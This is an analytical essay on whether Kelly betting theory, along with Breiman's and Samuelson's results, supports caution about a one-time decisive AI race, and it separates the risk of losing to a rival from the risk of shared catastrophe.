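# Whether growth-optimal betting arguments apply to a single decisive AI race

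## The rule against staking everything, and the race it is applied to

Growth-optimal betting, better known as Kelly betting, is a rule for deciding how much to bet when the odds favour the bettor. On each bet, the bettor stakes the share of current wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. John L. Kelly Jr. of Bell Labs derived the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), and gamblers and investors have used it since. It implies that nobody should bet everything on anything short of a certainty. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied this conclusion to AI development. If the bankroll stands for a nation's future, or all of humanity's, then building a technology that might destroy that future looks like betting the entire bankroll, and under the Kelly rule no prize is big enough to justify that. But Kelly's gambler bets repeatedly and reinvests the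 winnings, while a race for supremacy in AI may happen only once, so it is far from obvious that the rule applies to the race.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the argument in "Kelly Bets on Civilization" (2023). He was responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI to the activists who stifled nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s and so unintentionally kept the world burning coal. Alexander agreed about nuclear power but used an analogy to casino betting to argue that AI is different.

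In the casino's only game, a player with $1,000 may bet any amount, once a day, on a double-or-nothing coin flip. The player is slightly psychic and calls the flip correctly 75% of the time, so each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average. Betting everything every day gives the highest average result but makes bankruptcy nearly certain before long. Alexander, who warns that he is bad at math, thinks the right bet is half the player's money. He considers science and technology good bets and says society has mostly recovered from the ones it lost, such as leaded gasoline and thalidomide. But he argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting 100%, which one should never do, however good the bet.

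He closes by comparing a world that tries ten things like nuclear power with one that tries ten things like AI, where each attempt has a 50-50 chance of going well. The first world probably ends up with a few people dead in accidents and everyone else safe and rich. The second has a 1/1024 chance of unimaginable abundance and a 1023/1024 chance that everybody is dead.

The figure of 1/1024 is (1/2)^10, the chance that ten coin flips in a row all go well. It assumes that a civilization that survives its first such bet will make nine more. With only one bet, the chance of survival is 1/2, which is still a dreadful gamble that most people would refuse without a theorem. The number of bets matters even more to the decision at milder odds. If each bet carries a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of survival is about 35% after ten bets and 90% after one. The other half of Alexander's comparison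 does not depend on the number of bets. A civilization that loses a bet on nuclear power still exists and can bet again, but one that loses a bet on AI, as he imagines it, does not. This is true even of a single bet, but it follows from how much can be lost rather than from Kelly's mathematics.

### Where the advice to bet half comes from

Let p be the probability of winning and b the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, so that b = 1 for double or nothing. Let f be the stake fraction, the share of current wealth that the bettor puts down, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + bf. A loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Writing ln for the natural logarithm, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from one bet is

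g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Starting wealth does not appear in this expression. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so starting wealth contributes a constant that the choice of f cannot affect, and a rich bettor and a poor one should stake the same share. To find the best share, set the slope of g to zero:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives bf = pb − (1 − p), and therefore

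f = p − (1 − p)/b.

In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), Ziemba and MacLean express the same formula as edge divided by odds, where the edge is the average profit on a dollar staked, so a bettor with no edge stakes nothing.

For Alexander's coin, p = 0.75 and b = 1, so f = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. He had the math right. At that stake g is 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5, or about 0.131, which corresponds to growth of about 14% a flip. This is the rate at which wealth grows over a long run of flips, when about three quarters of them have been wins, and it is well below the 25% that the bettor gains per flip on average. The two measures come apart further as the stake goes up:

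| Stake fraction | Average gain per flip | Long-run growth per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 14.0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% |
| 100% | 50% | total loss |

The average keeps rising up to a stake of 100%. Long-run growth peaks at the Kelly stake, then falls, and turns negative above a stake of about 84%. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, calls this stake the critical fraction. Anyone who keeps staking more than that on a favourable coin will, with probability one, see their wealth shrink toward zero.

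Alexander's figures for the player who bets everything are mostly correct. Five straight wins turn $1,000 into $32,000, and the chance of this is 0.75^5, about 24%. The average after five flips is therefore about $7,594 (he rounds it to $7,500), and in the other 76% of cases the player has nothing. He gives $1,008 for the timid player who bets one dollar a day, but five one-dollar bets earn an average of 50 cents each, which makes $1,002.50. He also writes a few too many nines in the chance of ruin after fifty flips, which is 99.99994%. Neither error affects the argument. A player who bets half their money each time has an average of about $3,052 after five flips and a median of about $2,531, and still has $31.25 after losing all five.

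The Kelly stake f never exceeds the probability of success p, however large the payoff odds b become. In Alexander's 50-50 bet on AI, the stake would be zero if success paid one to one and 49.95% of the bettor's wealth if it paid a thousand to one. No payoff, however large, would raise it above half. The Kelly rule prohibits betting everything because the term ln(1 − f) falls without limit as f approaches 1, so any chance of loss, multiplied by that term, eventually outweighs any prize.

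The rule is otherwise not very cautious. Ziemba and MacLean point out that a coin with a 99% chance of winning calls for a stake of 98% of the bettor's wealth. They also describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but Pabrai put in 10%.

Alexander does not hold to the prohibition strictly. He concedes that every technology has some risk of destroying the world and puts the risk from the first vaccination at 0.000000001%, yet he is plainly in favour of vaccination. If going ahead stakes everything, the expected logarithm is minus infinity at that risk just as it is at 50%, so the rule forbids both. He must therefore be using something other than the Kelly rule to decide which world-ending risks are small enough to take. Presumably he weighs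 how likely and how bad the outcomes are in the ordinary way, and that method applies to a single bet without the Kelly rule.

### Utility, and two ways to arrive at the logarithm

Economists do that weighing with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. Utility need not rise in proportion to wealth, but for a risk-neutral person it does. Each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last, so only the average outcome counts, and they should stake everything on every toss of Alexander's coin. Thorp agrees that staking everything maximizes expected wealth, and notes that staking a fraction 2p − 1 (half, for this coin) maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

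Log utility assumes that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps, so a person with log utility is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving, though the bet raises average wealth by 25%. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this utility in 1738, partly to deal with the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each tail. The average prize is infinite, since every possible length of game adds another half-dollar to it, yet few people would pay much to play. Ziemba and MacLean calculate that the expected logarithm of the prize is log 2, which is the utility of a certain two dollars.

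Risk neutrality and log utility are two points on a scale that economists call relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra wealth loses value. Risk neutrality is 0 and log utility is 1, but the scale continues past 1. Someone at 2 would stake about 27% of their wealth on Alexander's coin, close to what gamblers call half Kelly, which means staking half of what the formula advises.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended risk neutrality even when the stake was the whole Earth. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him what the chance was of anything being left after repeated double-or-nothing gambles on the Earth. Bankman-Fried replied that one might instead gamble one's way into an enormously valuable existence. *Fermi Paradox and the St Petersburg Paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the exchange. A risk-neutral planner would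 also take Alexander's 50-50 bet on AI if success would more than double the value of the world, while a planner with log utility would refuse it however large the gain.

Kelly denied that his rule rests on log utility. His gambler maximizes the expected logarithm, he wrote, for a reason that "has nothing to do with" the value the gambler puts on money: logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers (the tendency of the share of wins to settle near p as the bets mount up) applies to their sum. The post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues instead that if maximizing expected money seems wrong for a series of bets, it must also be wrong for one, and that any appeal the Kelly rule has must come from the chooser's utility being roughly logarithmic. Some of Alexander's readers said much the same, and the economist Paul Samuelson had long attacked the idea that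 a long series of bets could make the logarithm right for people with other utilities. Kelly's reason does not carry over to an AI race that happens once, because there is no series over which logarithms could add up, but an argument from utility could still apply to the decision whether to enter.

### What makes an AI race decisive

In this report, a decisive AI race is a contest over advanced AI whose winner gains lasting dominance and whose losers cannot re-enter. The ordinary rivalry between AI companies need not be one. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025), a post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, starts from Bostrom's concept. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, claimed in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter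 of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay critical of this outlook, traces it through the leading American AI companies to President Trump, who has announced that America is going to win.

None of this shows that a decisive race is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Mateusz has doubts, observing that the United States was by all measures more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Being much stronger than a rival may not be enough to settle the rival's future for good. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed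 to an AI Race?*, leave the matter open by making the winner's advantage a variable that runs from 0, where winning first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything, with a decisive race at or near 1.

A country that enters the race takes two gambles: it may lose to its rival, or the AI may escape everyone's control, in which case the rival loses too. People often conflate these when they argue about the race. Roussel and colleagues separate them by giving each state three possible outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss in which the rival wins without disaster, and a catastrophe that is ruinous for all. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the same separation, modeling the race as a problem of investment timing. Whoever comes second receives approximately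 nothing, and ruin imposes an additional loss on both players, whoever caused it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the separation matters. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that two countries race at that risk and are otherwise evenly matched. Each then has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and a 42.5% chance of a safe loss, and there is a 15% chance that nobody wins. A patriot who counts subjugation as ruin will say that the country faces a 57.5% chance of losing everything. Someone whose bankroll is humanity will say 15%, because after a safe loss billions of people are still alive and the gains from AI exist, though under a rival's control. Alexander's argument concerns the 15% risk of catastrophe, while the case for racing rests on the 42.5% risk of a safe loss. Advocates of racing are in effect offering to accept a higher risk of catastrophe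 in exchange for a lower risk of losing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might make this trade, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Treating both outcomes as a wealth of zero does not help either, because the Kelly rule then cannot rank the two options. Racing risks a zero, and so does standing aside while the rival races, so the expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity for both.

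### What the Kelly argument needs

The case for maximizing growth, as opposed to the bare formula, rests on five conditions:

1. There are many bets.
2. The results compound, so that each bet draws on whatever the earlier ones left.
3. The bettor can stake any fraction of current wealth.
4. The odds are known, and they stay the same from bet to bet.
5. The reserve, meaning the wealth the bettor does not stake, is safe whatever happens to the bet.

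Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against being rich. He called the reinvestment of profits and control over the size of the stake "essential requirements" of his theory. In his example of betting without reinvestment, a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but forbids him to bet his winnings. He should put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest average return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Repetition alone is therefore not a reason to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, since a gambler making many bets that do not compound does better by maximising average return.

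The odds don't have to be fixed. Thorp notes that the main results hold when the available bets change over time, and even when they depend on one another to some degree. Knowing the odds is harder to do without. Suppose Alexander's psychic is right only 60% of the time but believes the figure is 75%. She keeps betting half her money when the Kelly stake is 20%. She still gains 10% a flip on average, but her long-run growth is about −3% a flip, so she slowly goes broke even though the bet is in her favor. For AI, nobody has anything close to known odds. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of researchers, which they caution are very uncertain. Median forecasts of human extinction in these surveys are often near 5%, while between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

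The safe reserve is easy to miss because in a casino it is the money still in the player's pocket. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman had to model it explicitly. He assumes that money is infinitely divisible and treats holding some back as another bet, on an event that is certain to happen, which returns exactly the amount staked. A gambler who loses every other bet still gets this money back. If uncontrolled AI destroys a civilization, it also destroys whatever that civilization held back, so the civilization has no equivalent of the bet that always returns its stake.

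## What repetition proves about growth-optimal betting, and what one bet leaves of it

The proofs that growth-optimal betting is best in the long run all start from the same fact, which is that a bettor who reinvests multiplies their wealth instead of adding to it. Suppose a gambler starts with wealth V(0), stakes the fraction f on each of N flips of Alexander's coin, and wins W of them. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so the gambler ends, as Kelly wrote it, with

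V(N) = V(0) × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^(N − W).

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N gives the average growth per flip:

(1/N) ln(V(N)/V(0)) = (W/N) ln(1 + f) + (1 − W/N) ln(1 − f).

Only W/N, the share of flips won, is random here. By the law of large numbers, it converges to p with probability one as the number of flips grows. The right-hand side therefore converges to p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), which is g(f), the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from a single flip. Repetition contributes only this convergence, which makes g(f) the growth rate that the gambler will actually get over an endless series of flips. For one flip, g(f) can still be calculated, but it is only an average of two logarithms, and a gambler may have no reason to care about it.

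The law of large numbers fixes the long-run growth rate but leaves the final sum very uncertain. A gambler who stakes half their wealth on each of 100 flips, with a 75% chance of winning each at even odds, has a median result of 75 wins, which would multiply their wealth about 480,000 times. People in this debate usually mean the median when they refer to the typical outcome. The number of wins commonly differs from 75 by four or five, and because turning one loss into a win triples the final sum, a difference of four wins changes it by a factor of 81. The average result is 1.25^100, or about 4.9 billion times the starting wealth. This is some ten thousand times the median, and the gambler has only about a 2% chance of reaching it. The gap between the average and the median widens as the series gets longer, and much of the argument over the Kelly rule is about which of the two a gambler should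 care about.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Suppose two gamblers bet on the same flips. The Kelly gambler stakes half his wealth each time, and the other stakes a different fixed fraction f. In the long run, the logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly gambler's wealth to the other's grows by g(0.5) − g(f) per flip, which is positive because a stake of half maximizes g. So the ratio grows without limit, and with probability one the Kelly gambler eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Kelly proved this for a game that never ends, and only against rivals who also divide their money in a fixed way. He noted that someone still had to prove whether varying the stakes could do better.

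Breiman did so five years later. He allowed any strategy, including one that responds to all past results, and compared the resulting fortune with that of a Kelly gambler, who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth at every play. The ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's converges to a finite limit with probability one, and the average value of that limit is at most 1. If the rival never risks going broke and plays an essentially different strategy, the ratio goes to zero.

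At each play, the rival strategy's expected logarithmic return falls short of the best available one by some amount, possibly zero. The rival is "essentially different" if these shortfalls add up to infinity over the endless game. Thorp warns that the phrase "conceals subtleties which are not generally appreciated", and he blames it for several errors in another researcher's work.

One of these subtleties matters a great deal for a bet that happens once. Suppose a gambler stakes 90% of her money on the first flip and half on every flip after that. She has a 75% chance of winning the first flip, which leaves her with 1.9 times her starting wealth when the Kelly gambler has 1.5 times. If she loses, she has 0.1 times her starting wealth and the Kelly gambler has 0.5 times. They bet alike from then on, so she stays either 27% ahead or 80% behind forever. The average ratio of her wealth to the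 Kelly gambler's is 0.75 × 1.9/1.5 + 0.25 × 0.1/0.5, or exactly 1, the most that Breiman's theorem allows. Because she deviated only once, her total shortfall is finite and her strategy is not essentially different.

The theorems therefore don't settle how to place any single bet, even in an infinite series. They compare policies for the whole series, and they treat a policy that departs from Kelly once as equivalent to Kelly. Going all in on the first flip is a harsher case, because a gambler who loses cannot play on, and Breiman excluded such strategies from his infinitely-ahead result. But the arithmetic is similar. The gambler who goes all in has a 75% chance of staying a third richer than the Kelly gambler for good and a 25% chance of having nothing, so the ratio of her wealth to the Kelly gambler's averages 1.

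Breiman's other main result concerns which strategy takes the fewest plays, on average, to reach a fixed sum of money. In the limit, as the goal grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time than Kelly's. Multiplying one's wealth by a thousand takes about 53 flips at the growth rate of someone who stakes half, and about 72 at that of someone who stakes a quarter. For nearer goals, another strategy may be faster on average, but Breiman proved that its advantage is always less than a constant that is the same for every goal and strategy. For Alexander's coin, the constant is about three flips, which hardly matters for a distant goal but makes the theorem uninformative when there is only one flip.

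The bets need not be identical or independent. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) places no restriction on how returns behave from one period to the next. If an investor maximizes the expected logarithmic return at each stage, given what is known at the time, no rival can repeatedly pull ahead by an exponentially growing factor. This makes it easier to apply the Kelly rule to a civilization that faces a new technology every generation, rather than repeated tosses of the same coin. But the theorem still requires an endless series of bets, and it allows a rival to gain a one-off lead of 27% and keep it.

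### The same coin with fewer flips

Thorp concedes that the number of bets in any real application is finite, so the Kelly gambler is only probably ahead, and he says that much work remained to be done on how fast that probability approaches one. The approach can be slow. On Alexander's coin, a gambler who stakes half of their money is ahead of one who stakes a quarter with probability 75% after one flip, 78% after ten and 93% after a hundred. The first figure has nothing to do with growth, because whoever stakes more is ahead after one flip if the coin comes up right, and the chance of that is 75%.

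This puts the Kelly gambler at a disadvantage against a rival who stakes more than half their wealth. A gambler who stakes everything on each flip is ahead after N flips if she has won every flip, which has probability 0.75^N, and is otherwise broke. Starting wealth in the table is 1.

| Flips | Chance that all-in is ahead | Median, all in | Median, staking half | Average, all in | Average, staking half |
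|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 56% | 4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 42% | 0 | 1.13 | 3.38 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 32% | 0 | 1.69 | 5.06 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 24% | 0 | 2.53 | 7.59 | 3.05 |

After one or two flips, the all-in gambler is more likely to be ahead of the one who stakes half, and has the higher average and median. Staking half gives the better typical outcome only from the third flip on. The objection to staking everything on a single bet at these odds is therefore the 25% chance of being left with nothing, and its strength depends on how bad it is to have nothing.

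A gambler might instead want to reach a particular sum within a fixed number of plays. Breiman solved this problem too, for coins. The strategy with the best chance of reaching the target is the same for every favourable coin, and it sometimes involves staking everything. By his formula, a gambler using it on Alexander's coin has a 75% chance of doubling their money in one flip, 90% in five and 95% in ten. For a gambler who stakes half each time, the chances are 0%, 63% and 78%. The first is 0% because winning one flip adds only 50%. Breiman proved that the gap between the two strategies disappears as the number of plays grows, whatever the target. He concluded that the Kelly strategy is suboptimal in a finite game but a good approximation in a long one.

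The Kelly stake does not depend on the number of flips. The expected logarithm of wealth after N flips is ln V(0) + N g(f), so the same f maximizes it for every N. For Alexander's coin, the stake is half the bettor's wealth, whether there is one flip or a thousand. Someone facing a single bet can still apply the formula, but they have no long-run growth rate to maximize and no distant goal to reach sooner, so Kelly's and Breiman's reasons for choosing the stake no longer apply.

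The rule also sometimes advises a stake that is tolerable only if more bets follow. On a coin that wins 99% of the time, it advises betting 98% of one's wealth. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) calculates that over 252 flips, one for each trading day of a year, the gambler has a 92% chance of at some point losing 98% or more of their peak wealth. A gambler who can keep flipping will probably recover quickly, since six straight wins more than make up for one loss and have a probability of about 94%. A person who made the same bet once and lost would have 2% of their wealth left and no way to recover the rest.

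If repetition does not determine the stake, the gambler needs another basis for choosing it. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, start by observing that a series of N bets is mathematically equivalent to one bet on the entire sequence of results. On this view, a long series is the same kind of decision as a single bet, except that nearly all the probability falls on sequences with about the expected share of wins, so the gambler can plan for those. When N is small, the share of wins varies more, and the gambler has to trade the size of the win against the chance of getting it.

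The best bet for each trade-off blends the true probabilities with the probabilities implied by the bookmaker's odds, in a proportion set by a number η. At η = 0 the gambler takes no risk, and at η = 1 bets as Kelly recommends. For Alexander's coin, the stake as a fraction of wealth is (3^η − 1)/(3^η + 1), which is 27% at η = 1/2 and 50% at η = 1. Arcos and colleagues show that people with different levels of constant relative risk aversion would choose these stakes. So in a single bet, the Kelly stake is right only for people with log utility.

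### Average outcomes or typical ones

In the 2021 LessWrong post *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM opened by insisting that Kelly is about repeated bets, though he later regretted the opening and added "just" to the title. His basic example is a stock that is equally likely to rise or fall by 1% each day. Its average daily gain is zero, but one rise and one fall leave an investor with 0.9999 of the original money, and the losses accumulate. This effect typically hurts investors who put everything into risky assets, even when the average return is positive, so they should hold some money back.

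SimonM agrees that the Kelly rule also maximizes log utility and considers the two descriptions equivalent. He prefers to think in terms of repetition because he has no real sense of his own utility function but does know that "I want my actions to be repeatable without risking ruin". That is a sensible reason for caution, but it applies only to actions one means to repeat. He also lists among Kelly's merits that any other strategy can beat it at most half the time. This is false for one or two flips of Alexander's coin, where going all in beats Kelly 75% of the time after one flip and 56% after two.

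The researcher Abram Demski replied in the comments from the position of a strict Bayesian, who weighs every possible outcome by its probability, though he says he is not quite one himself. He argued that the effect that worries SimonM is not a problem for such a person if they are risk-neutral. When bets are independent, the average of a product of returns equals the product of their averages. A gambler therefore maximizes their average money after two bets by maximizing the average on each bet in turn. The same is true for any number of bets, so a risk-neutral gambler goes all in every time.

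On Alexander's coin, betting everything on each of N flips multiplies the starting money by 1.5^N on average, compared with 1.25^N for betting half. After 100 flips, the all-in gambler has about a three in ten trillion chance of having any money left, but if she does, she has 2^100 times what she started with. For a risk-neutral person, this more than makes up for all the other cases. Sam Bankman-Fried used the same reasoning to defend repeated gambles with the Earth at stake.

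Demski concludes that most attempts to justify Kelly by repetition assume, openly or not, that typical outcomes are what matter. A strict Bayesian would answer that average outcomes matter. Demski is right about the standard derivation, which relies on the law of large numbers. That law describes what happens with probability close to one and leaves out the rest, including the long winning streaks that contribute most of the average.

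The disagreement can also be put in terms of the order of limits. If one averages over all outcomes and then lets the number of flips grow, the all-in gambler's average wealth goes to infinity. Letting the number of flips grow first sends her wealth to zero with probability one, so the average is zero too. *A non logarithmic argument for Kelly*, a post answering Demski, defends the Kelly rule with an argument that depends on such an order, and acknowledges that switching the argument's two limits produces the all-in strategy. With a single bet there is no limit to take, so this defence does not apply.

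The economist Jan Mossin showed that a whole class of risk-averse people never come to act like Kelly gamblers, however many bets they face. In Thorp's summary of the result, the best strategy is to bet a fixed fraction for people with log utility and for those with power utilities, which have constant relative risk aversion. Someone whose relative risk aversion is 2 stakes 27% on Alexander's coin, rather than the Kelly stake of half, whether one flip remains or a million. Demski later suspected something like the opposite, that enough bets would make anyone at all risk-averse act like a Kelly gambler. That would give the argument from repetition a fallback, but he admitted that he could not complete the argument. SimonM himself cites Mossin and asks why repetition should get all the attention if so much reduces to one period. He falls back on the point that people do not know their utility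 functions. Samuelson pressed the objection to the argument from repetition much harder.

Judging bets by their typical outcome has some appeal in a long series, where the all-in gambler's fortune exists only in cases too unlikely for anyone ever to see. It is a terrible way to judge a single bet, because a disaster with a probability below one half doesn't affect the median, however bad the disaster is. A planner who judged one AI race this way would accept a 49% risk of extinction. An argument for caution that rests on typical outcomes therefore doesn't carry over from repeated bets to a single race, where the same reasoning would support going ahead at most of the odds people discuss.

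Demski also raised a difficulty for the strict Bayesian. A gambler who maximizes average money will, with very high probability, lose all of it rather quickly, and Demski asked whether natural selection would produce such agents. Another commenter added that selection may well favour agents that maximize some expected utility, but it need not favour every utility, and the survivors of many compounding bets would act as if their utility were logarithmic. Demski largely agreed, and thought that trading strategies that evolved under something like Kelly's conditions would end up resembling Kelly's, though he called the resulting position piecemeal and fragile.

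The strength of this reply again depends on the number of bets. Imagine a thousand all-in gamblers and a thousand who stake half, each with a dollar and their own copy of Alexander's coin. After one flip, about 750 of the all-in gamblers still have money, and together they hold about $1,500, compared with $1,250 for the cautious group. After ten flips only about 56 of them remain, but on average they hold 86% of all the money. By the thirtieth flip there is an 84% chance that none are left. If all the gamblers had to bet on the same coin, the entire all-in group would be wiped out at the first loss, typically within three flips. Selection eventually removes reckless gamblers, but it takes time and requires a population that includes someone more careful. Humanity is a single player, so if it bets everything on AI once and loses, there is no other, more cautious humanity to take its place.

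## Samuelson's objections to maximizing expected log wealth

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) begins with a bet he offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if he was right and losing $100 if he was wrong. One of them, a "distinguished scholar", refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200. But he was willing to make the bet 100 times in a row, since the law of large numbers would then make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

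The colleague was right about the probabilities. He needed only 34 wins in 100 to make money, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of winning fewer at about 1 in 2,300. The average gain is $5,000. Samuelson answered that the colleague could now lose as much as $10,000, even if a large loss was unlikely. Because the colleague professed to maximize expected utility, he had to weigh every outcome by its probability, not just consider how likely he was to gain.

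Samuelson then proved that if a person who maximizes expected utility would refuse a certain bet at every level of wealth within some range, they must also refuse any series of such bets, provided that the bets are independent and cannot take them outside the range. For the colleague's 100 bets, Stefánsson calculates that the range runs from $9,900 below the colleague's current wealth to $19,800 above it, because the first 99 bets could leave him anywhere between the two.

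The proof is clearest if one starts from the last bet. Whatever happened in the first 99, the colleague's wealth is still in the range where he dislikes the bet, so adding the hundredth lowers his expected utility. He should prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson also argued that a bet someone refuses is unfair in utility, even if it is more than fair in dollars, and that a series of unfair games is itself unfair.

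Samuelson's informal version of the argument starts from the first bet, and the philosopher Lara Buchak objected that someone who knows more bets are coming might accept the first one for that reason. Working backwards from the last bet avoids her objection. But Stefánsson finds that the argument still depends on the dominance principle that if you would decline another bet however the earlier ones turned out, you should prefer the package without it. Expected utility theory entails this principle, but Stefánsson thinks that people who consider risk aversion rational have good reason to reject it, and someone who cares about the riskiness of the whole package might well do so. The theorem therefore applies to people who accept expected utility theory, as the colleague did, but not to everyone.

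Compounding bets like Kelly's easily meet the theorem's condition, because a person with constant relative risk aversion judges a given stake fraction the same way at any level of wealth. Take someone whose relative risk aversion is 3, so that their utility is proportional to −1/W², where W is wealth, and who must either stake half their wealth on Alexander's coin or not bet. If they start with wealth of 1, one flip raises the average of 1/W² from 1 to 0.75/1.5² + 0.25/0.5², or 1.33. This lowers their expected utility, so they should refuse. After N flips the average is 1.33^N, so every further flip makes the series worse for them. They should refuse even a series of a hundred flips, which would typically multiply their wealth by about 480,000.

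### Refusing one bet and accepting many

With bets of a fixed dollar amount, the condition is harder to meet. According to Hammarlid's *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (2002), the economist Stephen Ross showed in 1999 that only linear and exponential utilities lead people to reject the same gambles at all levels of wealth. Ross also described a class of utilities with which a person who refuses a single favourable bet will accept a long enough series. Hammarlid explains that adding bets makes an overall loss less likely but the worst losses bigger. If the probability of a loss falls faster than its disutility grows, the person eventually accepts.

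The colleague's stated reason for refusing could put him in this position. Suppose that each dollar he loses below his present wealth matters to him 2.5 times as much as each dollar he gains above it. One bet gives him an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, which he counts as −250. The average is −25, so he refuses. Two bets give him a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, which he counts as −500. The average is +25, so he accepts. He isn't contradicting the theorem, because he would want the second bet whether he won or lost the first. Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel gave examples of this type in 1983, using utilities with a kink at a particular level of wealth.

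In a footnote, Samuelson warned against "undue extrapolation" of the theorem. He allowed that a long series might be worth taking if a person would accept the single bet at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, argues that this concession was largely unnecessary. He considers people who become more willing to risk a fixed sum as they get richer, which economists usually assume and which holds for everyone with constant relative risk aversion above zero. For small bets, he proves that such people need more wealth to accept a longer series.

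Whelan confirms this by calculation for larger bets, excluding any series that could leave the person with nothing. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once, $435 to accept it twice, $580 for five times and $1,103 for eleven. Someone too poor to accept one bet should therefore refuse several, as Samuelson thought. But some people who would accept one should refuse two, which the 1963 theorem does not imply. Ross reached a different result partly because he allowed people to end up with large negative wealth, which Whelan rules out.

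Whelan also tried to find a level of risk aversion that would explain the colleague's choices. At a wealth of $10,001, refusing the single bet requires a relative risk aversion above 48, while accepting a hundred of them requires one below 8.5, so no single level explains both. Whelan concludes that the man was either joking or did not maximize expected utility.

The colleague's answer would be easier to defend if he could stop whenever he liked. The economist Christian Gollier proved that, if they can quit after losses, people of the kind Whelan studies will start a series of bets that they would refuse individually. Samuelson ruled out quitting by requiring the bettor to complete the whole series.

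Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to split the one bet into a hundred bets of $1 against $2, instead of asking to add more bets. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. Its owners get safety by dividing the risk among more people. Samuelson wrote that anyone who maximizes expected utility will take a favourable bet if it is divided finely enough, because over a small enough range of wealth each dollar is worth about the same as the next.

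### Almost surely ahead

Samuelson criticized the Kelly rule directly in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), whereas his 1963 paper doesn't mention Kelly. He granted that someone who follows the rule is "virtually certain" to end a long series of bets richer than someone who follows another strategy, but denied that the rule therefore maximizes expected utility for any finite number of bets, or even comes close as the number grows.

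A teaching handout by Fight Finance reproduces a gamble from that paper, in which each dollar invested returns $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. The average return is $1.50, but a win and a loss turn a dollar into 81 cents, so money left in the gamble typically shrinks by about 10% a round. After 1,000 rounds, an investor who put everything in each time has only about a 0.1% chance of being ahead of someone who kept their cash. Yet a person whose utility is the square root of their wealth (a relative risk aversion of 1/2) should value each round as highly as a certain 20% gain, and 1,000 rounds as highly as 1,000 such gains in a row. The square root reduces the weight of the fortunes produced by rare winning streaks, but those fortunes still add more to expected utility than all the losses subtract.

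Samuelson also considered people whose utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. Always betting the same fraction of their wealth is not the best strategy for them. They should usually take more risk than the Kelly bettor when poor and less when rich.

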